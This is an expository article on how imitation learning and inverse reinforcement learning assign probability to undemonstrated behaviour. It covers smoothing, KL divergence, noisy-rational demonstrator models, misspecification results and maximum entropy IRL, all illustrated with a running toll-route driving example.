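# Keeping non-zero probability on alternatives to demonstrated behaviour in learned reward and policy models

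## Demonstrations, learned models and what a probability of zero does

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour from recorded examples instead of hand-written rules. Each recording, called a demonstration, might show a person driving a car, guiding a robot arm or writing an answer to a question. A learning algorithm fits a model to a collection of demonstrations. No collection covers everything the demonstrator could have done, so the model has to assign a probability, possibly zero, to each alternative, meaning behaviour that was available but not demonstrated. The same problem arises when a system tries to infer the aim behind the behaviour, because it has to assign a probability to every aim that fits the data less well than the best one.

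Suppose, for example, that a driver makes ten trips between the same two places, with three routes to choose from. Eight trips follow a toll-free route, two follow a route with one toll, and none follows a route with two tolls. Dividing each count by ten gives the probabilities (0.80, 0.20, 0). This is the maximum likelihood estimate, because no other assignment of probabilities makes the ten recorded trips more probable. Adding one to each count before dividing gives 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, or (0.69, 0.23, 0.08). The two models differ only modestly on the routes the driver took, but only the second gives the two-toll route a non-zero probability.

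### Policies, trajectories and rewards

In the standard notation, the learner is in a state s at each step and takes an action a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T) records one complete run. A reward function R(s, a) scores each action in each state, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over the run, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. In the toll example there is one state, each route is an action, each trip is a trajectory, and a reward function might deduct points for tolls and travel time.

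Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, distinguish two ways to use demonstrations. Behaviour cloning learns the policy directly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes its probabilistic form, which minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, the sum of −ln π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then derives a policy from it. The textbook gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no demonstrations to learn from at intersections the expert never visited. An IRL system may learn that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference that also applies to streets that appear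 in no demonstration.

### Support, entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

Four quantities describe how a model spreads its probability and how far it is from the data. The table uses natural logarithms. In the formulas, q is the distribution of the demonstrator's behaviour and p is the learner's model.

| Quantity | Formula | In plain words | Toll-route values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | {x : p(x) > 0} | The outcomes that the model allows at all | Two routes by counting, three after adding one |
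| Entropy | H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) | How spread out a distribution is: zero when one outcome is certain, largest when all are equally likely | 0.50 by counting, 0.79 after adding one, 1.10 at most |
| Cross-entropy | H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) ln p(x) | The average log-loss of the model on what the demonstrator does | On the ten trips: 0.50 by counting, 0.59 after adding one |
| KL divergence | D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] | The extra log-loss from using p when behaviour follows q | 0.09 from the counted frequencies to the add-one model |

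Cross-entropy equals H(q) + D(q‖p). The entropy of the demonstrator's behaviour, H(q), does not depend on the model p, so training with cross-entropy loss minimises D(q‖p).

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, compare the two ways of fitting a model p to a distribution q. Minimising D(q‖p) gives the moment projection, or M-projection, and minimising D(p‖q) gives the information projection, or I-projection. The results differ when q has several peaks and the model is too simple to reproduce them all. Suppose half of all drivers pass a lake on the left and half on the right, and the model can represent only one preferred direction with some spread around it. The M-projection averages the two peaks, so its preferred direction leads into the lake, while the I-projection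 fits only one of the peaks.

Zeros explain much of this difference. D(q‖p) is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, so minimising it pushes the model to cover everything in the data. Minimising D(p‖q) keeps the model within the demonstrated behaviour, because this divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to something the demonstrator never does. In the toll example, the divergence from the counted frequencies to the add-one model is 0.09. The reverse divergence is infinite because the add-one model gives some probability to the two-toll route, which has a counted frequency of zero.

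### Why zero differs in kind from a small number

Suppose trip eleven takes the two-toll route. The add-one model gave this event a probability of 1/13, so its log-loss on the trip is ln 13, or 2.56. The counting model gave it a probability of zero, so its log-loss is infinite, both on this trip and on average over all eleven, however well it predicted the other ten. By comparison, the add-one model's log-loss on the first ten trips was 0.09 per trip higher than the counting model's.

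The same difficulty has long affected models that predict text from counts of word sequences. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example of a training text that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers". If the pair appears in a test text, an unsmoothed model assigns probability zero to the whole text, and the usual score is undefined because it divides by that probability.

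Ten trips were weak evidence for a probability of zero in any case. After n independent trials without a success, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) use this standard bound in *The Invisible Leash*, a study of what reinforcement learning adds to language models. For n = 10 the limit is 0.26, so a driver who takes the two-toll route on a quarter of all trips could still produce the ten recorded ones.

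Adding one is a crude remedy, though. *Language Modeling* (2016), a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, likens the method to a flat tax, because it takes the same fraction of every outcome's probability and shares the total equally among all outcomes. That fraction is 3/13, or 23 per cent, in the toll example, and it grows with the number of possible outcomes. Jurafsky and Martin apply add-one smoothing to a collection of restaurant queries with a vocabulary of 1,446 words, and the probability of "to" after "want" falls from 0.66 to 0.26, because so much of the total has gone to pairs that never occurred. Adding a half instead of one takes a smaller fraction, and would give the two-toll route 0.04 instead of 0.08. But the shares are still equal, so if the list of routes included one that circled the city twice, that route would receive as much as the two-toll route. Other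 smoothing methods distribute the probability more selectively, for instance by estimating the probability of a rare three-word sequence from the two-word sequence inside it.

A counting model that gave the two-toll route zero probability can recover when someone refits it. With eleven trips on record, one of them by that route, the estimate becomes 1/11. Bayesian updating cannot raise a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule sets the posterior probability of a hypothesis h in proportion to P(data|h) × P(h), which is zero whenever P(h) is zero. Take the hypothesis that the driver's employer now pays the tolls, and suppose that each two-toll trip is fifty times as likely if this is true as if it is false. Two such trips raise the hypothesis from a prior of one in a thousand to 71 per cent. If the prior is a thousand times smaller, at one in a million, four trips raise it to 86 per cent. If the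 prior is zero, the probability stays at zero however many two-toll trips the driver makes.

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice to assign a prior probability of 0 only to logically false statements and 1 only to logically true ones. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

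A zero in the other factor, P(data|h), also rules out a hypothesis permanently. The hypothesis "this driver wants to avoid tolls and never errs" assigns probability zero to a one-toll trip, so the first such trip eliminates it. The hypothesis "this driver wants to avoid tolls and misses an exit on one trip in five" remains plausible after all ten trips. A learner that doesn't allow for error can therefore discard the right account of what a driver wants because of a single missed exit.

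Zeros also persist when a model trains on its own output. In reinforcement learning the model produces actions or answers, a scoring rule rewards them, and the algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. An answer that the model never produces earns no score, so nothing raises its probability. Wu and colleagues work out an idealised version in which training maximises expected reward minus τ times D(π‖q), where q is the model before training and τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving it. The solution is

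π(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. As in Bayes' rule, the new probability is the old one times a factor. Let the two-toll route earn a reward of 1 and the other routes 0, and choose τ so that the factor is 100. Starting from the add-one model, training lifts the two-toll route from 0.08 to 0.89. Starting from the counting model, it stays at zero for any τ.

In offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed log without new trials, some designers want untried actions to keep a probability of zero, since the log holds no evidence of how they turn out. *PIQL* (2025) defines a class of permitted policies in which π(a|s) = 0 wherever the policy that produced the log has probability zero. Methods that imitate the logged actions with positive weights automatically stay in this class through any number of rounds of improvement.

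### Neural networks and practical zeros

Most current models are neural networks. The network computes a score for each option, and a final step called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every option keeps some probability unless a separate rule sets it to zero. It is therefore more useful to ask how much probability a neural network gives each alternative than whether it gives any.

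For many purposes, a very small probability has the same practical effect as zero. If one sampled answer is correct with probability s, the chance of at least one correct answer among n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at one in a million, 8,192 samples contain a correct answer less than 1 per cent of the time. But 8,192 failures don't show that s is zero, since the 95 per cent upper limit on s is still about one in 2,700. Wu and colleagues therefore count a question as accessible to a model only if the model's chance of a correct answer exceeds a chosen threshold, rather than whenever that chance is above zero.

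Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, show that reinforcement learning can fail when a model's chance of producing a correct answer is practically zero. They gave a language model with 1.5 billion parameters a map in which ten branches, each ten points long, lead out from a centre, and asked for the path to a named endpoint. The model never produced a correct path. Four reinforcement learning methods all finished at zero success, although three of them include features meant to help when rewards are scarce, such as credit for intermediate steps or encouragement of varied answers. On a smaller map, where about 20 per cent of the model's answers were correct at the start, the model learned the task with all four methods.

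Changing the training data did work. When half the training problems were maps with five branches of five points, which the model could sometimes solve, training with the simplest of the four algorithms was enough for it to learn the large map. Two other kinds of easy map did not help. On maps with only two branches, the model learned to try two and stop, and on maps with branches only two points long, it learned to look the answer up. So the model needed some initial success on problems that required the same kind of search as the hard ones. The experiment covers one model and one artificial task, which is enough to show the mechanism but not how often it stalls training elsewhere.

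### Three reasons for leaving probability on an alternative

People who design learned reward and policy models give undemonstrated behaviour a non-zero probability for several reasons, which are easy to confuse because the number looks the same whatever the reason.

One reason to keep some probability on other behaviour is that the demonstrator varies or slips. The driver may like two routes about equally, or may miss an exit. The probability is then a frequency, which could be settled by observing more trips. If the driver takes the two-toll route once in a thousand trips, the correct figure is 0.001. Ignoring this variation also distorts the inferred rewards. Gammelli and colleagues point out that some IRL methods require the expert to outperform every rival policy, and that with an imperfect expert these methods can assign zero reward to everything. A later method, maximum margin planning,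 avoids this by penalising violations of the requirement instead of forbidding them.

Another reason is that the learner does not know what the demonstrator wants. In this case the learner should assign probabilities to reward functions, and to routes only indirectly through them. The driver may dislike paying, may prefer the scenery on the toll-free road, or may drop a child at a school along the way. All three aims fit the ten trips. Gammelli and colleagues call this reward ambiguity, and give the extreme case of a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. A thousand more trips under the same conditions would show more precisely how often the driver takes each route, but might still fit all three aims equally well. Observing the driver on a day when the tolls are suspended could help distinguish them.

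The last reason to keep the probability above zero is that later training may depend on it. If that training will reward short journeys, and the two-toll route is the fastest, the model has to try that route now and then for the reward to have any effect. A probability kept for this purpose is not an estimate of what the driver would do, and the right amount depends on how many samples the later training can use.

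These reasons can justify different probabilities for the same route. An accurate forecast of the driver would assign 0.001 to the two-toll route. A training run limited to a hundred samples would rarely encounter the route at that probability, so it would do better starting from 0.05. A forecaster should also predict the driver's missed exits, even though a self-driving car should not repeat them.

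## Treating the demonstrator as noisily optimal

A learner that allows for missed exits also needs a rule for how likely each mistake is. Most inverse reinforcement learning uses the noisy-choice model, also called the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people pick an option less often the worse it is:

P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(b)).

Here Q(a) is the value of option a, its immediate reward plus the expected reward afterwards, and the sum runs over all available options. The rationality coefficient β controls the noise. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β tends to infinity, all the probability goes to the best option. At any value in between, every option keeps a non-zero probability, and larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. If one mistake is a tenth as likely as the best choice, a mistake that loses twice as much value is a hundredth as likely.

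In tasks with several steps, defining Q requires a further assumption. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) distinguishes two versions of the model. In one, Q is the value of acting perfectly from the next step on, so people make mistakes now but plan as if they will never make another. In the other, Q accounts for their later mistakes. Cundy and Filan also cite a justification for the formula, which is that it gives the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good. Here β represents the amount of energy.

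### The toll driver under different values of β

The toll example has a single step, so Q equals the reward. Two hypotheses about the driver are "dislikes tolls", with a reward of minus one per toll, and "indifferent", with a reward of zero on every route. Under strict optimality, the two paid trips rule out "dislikes tolls".

With β = 2, each toll multiplies a route's weight by exp(−2), or 0.135. The three routes therefore have weights of 1, 0.135 and 0.018, and probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The ten recorded trips have probability 0.867⁸ × 0.117², or 0.0044, if the driver dislikes tolls, and (1/3)¹⁰, or 0.000017, if the driver is indifferent. The likelihood ratio is about 260 to 1 in favour of "dislikes tolls". Other values of β give very different ratios.

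| β | Probability of the two-toll route if the driver dislikes tolls | What the ten trips favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | Neither hypothesis |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | "Dislikes tolls", 24 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.016 | "Dislikes tolls", 260 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | "Dislikes tolls", 2.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | "Indifferent", 8,200 to 1 |
| Infinity | 0 | "Indifferent", with certainty |

A low β weakens the conclusion, but a high β reverses it. At β = 10, a driver who dislikes tolls would pay a toll on about one trip in 22,000, so two paid trips are stronger evidence than eight free ones.

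### Estimating β, and the cost of a wrong value

Observed choices alone cannot determine β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward. A driver with β = 2 who loses one point per toll behaves exactly like a driver with β = 1 who loses two. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, report that most earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a convenient value. They instead estimated β by giving people a known reward function to pursue and finding the value that made their choices most probable. If the toll driver had been pursuing a known reward of minus one per toll, the estimate would be 1.72, the value at which the model's average number of tolls per trip equals the recorded 0.2.

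Their simulations used a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours. The learner had 1,000 candidate reward functions, each assigning a number to every colour. It first estimated β from feedback on four known reward functions. It then received five pieces of feedback on an unknown one, averaged the candidates weighted by posterior probability, and planned for the average. Regret was scaled so that 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than chance. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default of 1, and almost as low as the true β. When the person was more consistent than the default implies, using the default raised regret only slightly.

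The toll table shows the same asymmetry. If a choice falls short of the best one by Δ under the true reward, the model gives it a probability of at most exp(−βΔ). A single mistake therefore counts exponentially more against the true reward as the assumed β rises, whereas a β that is too low only spreads the posterior over more candidates. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when choosing β.

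That advice suits a learner that infers a reward and then optimises it. A low β directly harms a learner that predicts or copies the driver, because at β = 0.5 it gives the two-toll route a probability of 19 per cent on each trip. A wrong β also misleads a learner that chooses which feedback to request. Demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when the simulated person was consistent, but choices between two paths were more informative when the person was noisy.

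Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who discounted the future too steeply and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with a full model of both biases. Fitting β did not help with simulated optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When this bias was strong, all the candidate rewards fitted the behaviour about equally badly, so no value of β could identify the true one.

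The researchers also tested seven people, who steered through the grid under time pressure with slippery controls. Fitting β lowered regret for their demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. These results agree with the simulations, but they come from only seven people on one task.

### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

A theorem seems to contradict the finding that a wrong β does harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the choice model are harmless when a learner has unlimited data. They required the inferred reward either to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, to rank all policies in the same order. The noisy-choice model meets the stricter standard however wrong β is, but not if there is any other kind of error.

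The explanation is that a learner can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward it infers. If it assumes β = 4 when the true value is 2, it will infer a penalty of half a point per toll instead of one point, which leaves the ranking of routes unchanged. The learner in the grid experiments could not do this because all its candidate rewards had the same overall size. It also had only five pieces of feedback.

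The noisy-choice model tolerates much more error by the looser standard, under which it works for any demonstrator who takes every action with non-zero probability and the best actions with the highest probability. The strict-optimality model tolerates no error by either standard.

All the standard models fail if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong picture of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error of this kind can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. To see why, let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and suppose γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so they do not affect behaviour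 and cannot be detected from the data, however large Φ is. But they cancel only if the discount factor is right. If the learner assumes γ₁ and the true value is γ₂, a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) is left, and a large enough Φ makes it outweigh the real reward.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. With β = 2, a driver who gains 0.001 points per toll and a driver who loses 0.001 make almost the same choices, yet an optimiser would route the first through tolls and the second around them.

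*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It too begins with a bad case, in which actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and a higher reward parameter θ favours higher actions. Suppose that people follow the noisy-choice model exactly, except that when θ is almost zero, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a tiny interval around 0.9. Given the action 0.9, a learner unaware of this exception infers a high θ, when a value near zero explains the action far better. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so the KL divergence between the true policy and the model can be arbitrarily small.

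Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, and prove a bound that excludes them. It assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become more attractive again as it rises further. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average D(person‖model),

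where the average runs over the states that the person visits. For a strict-optimality model, this divergence becomes infinite as soon as the person makes one mistake, so the bound is empty.

Hong and colleagues tested the bound on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, using several simulated biases and data from ten people. The human players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. In every test, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the learner's model approached the demonstrator's actual policy.

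The two research groups disagree mainly because they restrict the reward function to different degrees. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which rules out hidden additions such as Φ, and in each experiment they infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and object that rewards with nearly equal parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. So the hopeful bound is a reasonable guide for a reward built from a few meaningful features, but the negative results are more relevant for a reward that can take almost any form, such as a large neural network.

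### Why systematic bias is not noise

Random mistakes average out as data accumulate, but systematic ones do not. Suppose the driver dislikes tolls but wrongly believes that the one-toll route is free, and so takes it on half the trips. Under the hypothesis "dislikes tolls", a learner with β = 2 has to treat each of these trips as a slip, and slips should be rare. After 200 trips the data favour "indifferent" over "dislikes tolls" by about 7,000 to 1, and more trips would strengthen the error.

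In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once with a noisy-choice model at β = 10. Using the wrong model damaged the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The noisy-choice learner infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

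A learner can include a bias in its model if the designer knows which one to include. Cundy and Filan did this for people who plan with familiar routines. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. If they take the taxi, a learner that assumes noisily optimal choices might infer that they enjoy sitting in taxis. Adding routines to the model greatly improved predictions of players' goals in Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia articles.

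However, behaviour alone cannot show which bias to include. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a driver who always takes the toll-free route may dislike tolls and choose well, may love tolls and choose as badly as possible, or may have no preferences and act from habit.

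Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The habit explanation is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of human biases is long. The account with reversed preferences is about as simple as the correct one, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Watching the driver in other cities does not help either, because a planner that always picks the worst option does so everywhere. The simplicity argument is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the language used, but the theorem about fit does not rely on it.

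Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs some assumption about people that it could not get from observing them. The noisy-choice model makes one such assumption, that β is positive. A driver with β = −2 who gains a point per toll would make the same trips as a driver with β = 2 who loses a point per toll.

The designer must also decide what goes into the exponent. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, the usual model adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, replaced the sum with regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of optimal ones. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher sum of rewards, but the second has lower regret. In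 a grid world, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the usual model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies.

### Near-copies of an option

Another weakness of the noisy-choice model is that adding near-copies of an option moves probability towards it, because each copy receives its own share. Suppose a map lists ten versions of the one-toll route that differ only in their final side street. With β = 2, the probability of the toll-free route falls from 0.87 to 0.42, although the driver's tastes have not changed. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *LESS is More* that this problem is hard to avoid in robotics, because the possible paths form a continuum and some kinds of path have many more close neighbours than others.

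Their correction, called LESS, divides each path's weight by the density of similar paths:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′.

The similarity s(ξ, ξ′) follows a bell curve that peaks when the two paths have the same features and falls as their features diverge. In the toll example, each of the ten near-copies would have a density of about ten, so together they would count as one route, and the probability of the toll-free route would return to 0.87.

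The designer chooses the features and the width of the curve. If the curve is extremely wide, all paths count as equally similar and the formula reduces to the ordinary noisy-choice model. If it is extremely narrow, the correction affects only exact copies. Bobu and colleagues set the width automatically, choosing the value that best describes the spread of a sample of paths.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 77 people, who chose a path around an obstacle. In the group shown one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw two extra paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The noisy-choice model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, and LESS predicted no change. The observed share was 41 per cent, which differed significantly from the noisy-choice prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With only 37 people in that group,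 the true share could lie between about 25 and 57 per cent. The study is therefore good evidence against a drop as large as the noisy-choice model predicted, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Bobu and colleagues also report more accurate reward inference with LESS in simulations.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

The noisy-choice model describes people whose behaviour has settled, but many demonstrators improve as they go. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated demonstrators that learned by trial and error on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions. Even after 181 runs, an observer that treated the demonstrators' behaviour as settled gave the true reward barely more than its starting probability of 4 per cent. The earliest runs were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people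 rehearse before recording begins. An observer that allowed for learning did better, even when it assumed a somewhat different learning rule. For one type of learner, it gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent under most of the rules that Giles and Chan tried.

People's choices while they are still learning can even reveal preferences that their later choices don't. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their presses show nothing about their taste in fruit. But while they are still learning how the buttons work, they tend to repeat a press that produced the fruit they like.

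Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out how much of a learner's reward function an observer can recover in principle. They first assume only that the learner's average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by always guessing that the learner's latest action is the best one, because its total shortfall will be at most one point more than the learner's. But it cannot recover the rest of the reward function. For example, a driver who always takes the toll-free route behaves optimally if tolls are terrible, but also if all routes are equally good.

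The observer can recover more if the learner makes noisy choices from estimates that converge to the true rewards. Inverting the noisy-choice formula then gives the difference in reward between two actions as the difference in the logarithms of their frequencies, divided by β. With β = 2, the toll driver's frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 imply that one toll reduces the reward by ln(4)/2, or about 0.69 points. If the learner's total error after T steps grows like √T, the observer's total error grows slightly faster, like √(T ln T), so the observer's average error per step still tends to zero.

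This guarantee requires the observer to know β and applies only after the learner has tried every action. The ten recorded trips give no estimate for the two-toll route, because its observed frequency is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The error bound also loosens as the rarest action becomes rarer, so a nearly perfect demonstrator reveals little about how bad the alternatives are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer could also closely approximate, in KL divergence, the choice probabilities implied by the true rewards.

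## Maximum entropy over whole trajectories

The noisy-choice model starts from an assumption about how people err. Maximum entropy IRL reaches a closely related formula by fixing a few averages that the model has to reproduce, then spreading the probability as widely as those averages allow. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to predict taxi drivers' routes. A later variant, described below, had become the most popular form of IRL by the time Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

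### Matching the averages

The method describes each path ζ by a list of features f(ζ), quantities that add up along the way, such as miles of motorway, left turns or tolls. The reward of a path is θ·f(ζ), the weighted sum of its features, with weights θ. The average of each feature over the demonstrations is written f̃. If a learner's behaviour has the same averages, it earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are.

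Many different distributions usually match the averages. In the toll example, the only feature is the number of tolls, and its average over the ten trips is 0.2. Any distribution of the form (0.8 + t, 0.2 − 2t, t), with t between 0 and 0.1, has this average, so the two-toll route could have any probability from 0 to 10 per cent. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some paths over others for reasons not based on the features.

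To find it, maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) subject to two constraints: the feature averages must equal f̃, and the probabilities must sum to one. Attach a multiplier θ to the first constraint and λ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all allowed paths. The multipliers are the reward weights. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

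With x = exp(θ), the routes with zero, one and two tolls have weights 1, x and x². The average number of tolls is (x + 2x²)/(1 + x + x²), which equals 0.2 when x = 0.178. The probabilities are (0.826, 0.147, 0.026), so the route that no trip took gets 2.6 per cent. The weight θ is −1.72 per toll, the same size as the β fitted to the driver earlier, because the two models are the same when there is only one decision.

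The unseen route gets a positive share because the slope of −p ln p becomes infinite as p approaches zero, so moving a little probability onto an unused path always raises the entropy, provided the averages can still be matched. But if all ten trips had been toll-free, the average would be zero, and the only distribution with that average gives both toll routes a probability of zero. The fitted weight would then diverge to minus infinity.

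A learner can avoid this by matching the averages only approximately, which is reasonable when they come from a small sample. With a margin of 0.05 tolls, ten toll-free trips give probabilities of 0.952, 0.046 and 0.002. Ziebart and colleagues cite a proof that allowing such a margin is equivalent to penalising large weights, which keeps every weight finite and gives every allowed path a non-zero probability.

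### The worst-case guarantee

Another argument for maximum entropy is based on prediction. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) show that if a forecaster knows only certain averages of the true distribution, the maximum entropy distribution with those averages minimises the worst-case expected log-loss.

The toll example shows why. The maximum entropy forecast has a log-loss of 0.191 on a toll-free trip, and each toll adds 1.724. Because every toll adds the same amount, the average loss depends only on the average number of tolls per trip. For any driver who averages 0.2 tolls, it is 0.191 + 1.724 × 0.2, or 0.536. The forecast therefore does equally well on a driver who takes the one-toll route on two trips in ten and on a driver who takes the two-toll route on one trip in ten and never takes the one-toll route.

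No other forecast has a lower worst-case expected loss, because if the true distribution is the maximum entropy one, every other forecast has an expected loss above 0.536. The counting model does slightly better on the first driver, with a loss of 0.500, but its loss on the second is infinite. The add-one model's probabilities are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, so its loss also rises linearly with the number of tolls, and it averages 0.587 on both drivers.

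Grünwald and Dawid do not say whether people should use the maximum entropy principle. They note that preparing for the worst case has problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. The guarantee also assumes that the averages are correct. Two tolls in ten trips give an average of 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.13. If the driver's true average were 0.3, the expected loss would be 0.71.

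The choice of log-loss matters even more for the unseen route. Suppose the loss is instead squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, summed over the routes, where the outcome is 1 for the route taken and 0 for the others. Grünwald and Dawid show how to replace the usual entropy with one suited to another loss. For squared error, the best worst-case forecast of the toll driver is (0.8, 0.2, 0), which gives the two-toll route zero probability. The best forecast can give a route zero probability because the loss is still finite if the driver takes that route. Other IRL methods use other losses. *Maximum margin planning*, for instance, seeks a reward that puts the demonstrations ahead of every alternative by a margin, which *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control* describes as minimising a hinge loss.

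### How features and the list of paths set the probability

The figure of 2.6 per cent depends as much on the designer's choices as on the ten trips. The table shows the maximum entropy solution for the same trips under different choices.

| Features to match | Allowed routes | Toll-free | One toll | Two tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tolls | All three | 0.826 | 0.147 | 0.026 |
| Whether there is any toll | All three | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
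| A separate indicator for each route | All three | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Number of tolls | All three, with ten near-copies of the one-toll route | 0.80 | 0.20 in total | 0.0005 |
| Number of tolls | Two-toll route left out | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the only feature is whether a route has any toll, the two toll routes have identical features, so the model gives them equal probability. If every route has its own feature, the feature averages are the recorded frequencies. Only one distribution matches those averages, so maximising entropy has no effect, and the model reproduces the counting model, including its zero. More detailed features therefore make the model fit the data more closely but leave it less freedom to give probability to undemonstrated behaviour.

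Near-copies affect this model differently from the noisy-choice model with a fixed β. Because the average number of tolls has to stay at 0.2, ten versions of the one-toll route cannot have much more total probability than the single version had. Instead, the fitted weight per toll changes from −1.72 to −3.69. This penalty applies twice to the two-toll route, which has no copies to compensate, so its probability falls from 2.6 to 0.05 per cent.

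Shared features also determine how the policy behaves in states that no demonstration visits. A model that has learned a penalty for tolls, for example, will favour the free road at an unfamiliar junction too. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes that a learned policy should give all actions equal probability in a state that never appears in the data, but the guide's formulas imply this only if the actions lead to equal rewards.

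### Fitting the weights without listing every path

The weights that solve the entropy problem also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over the demonstrations, is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the observed feature averages minus the averages that the current model predicts. Fitting the toll example might begin with θ = 0, where all routes are equally likely and the model predicts one toll per trip. The gradient is 0.2 − 1, or −0.8. After a full step to θ = −0.8 the prediction falls to 0.52 tolls, and after another full step it is 0.38. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches 0.2. When the world is deterministic, the log-likelihood has no misleading local peaks.

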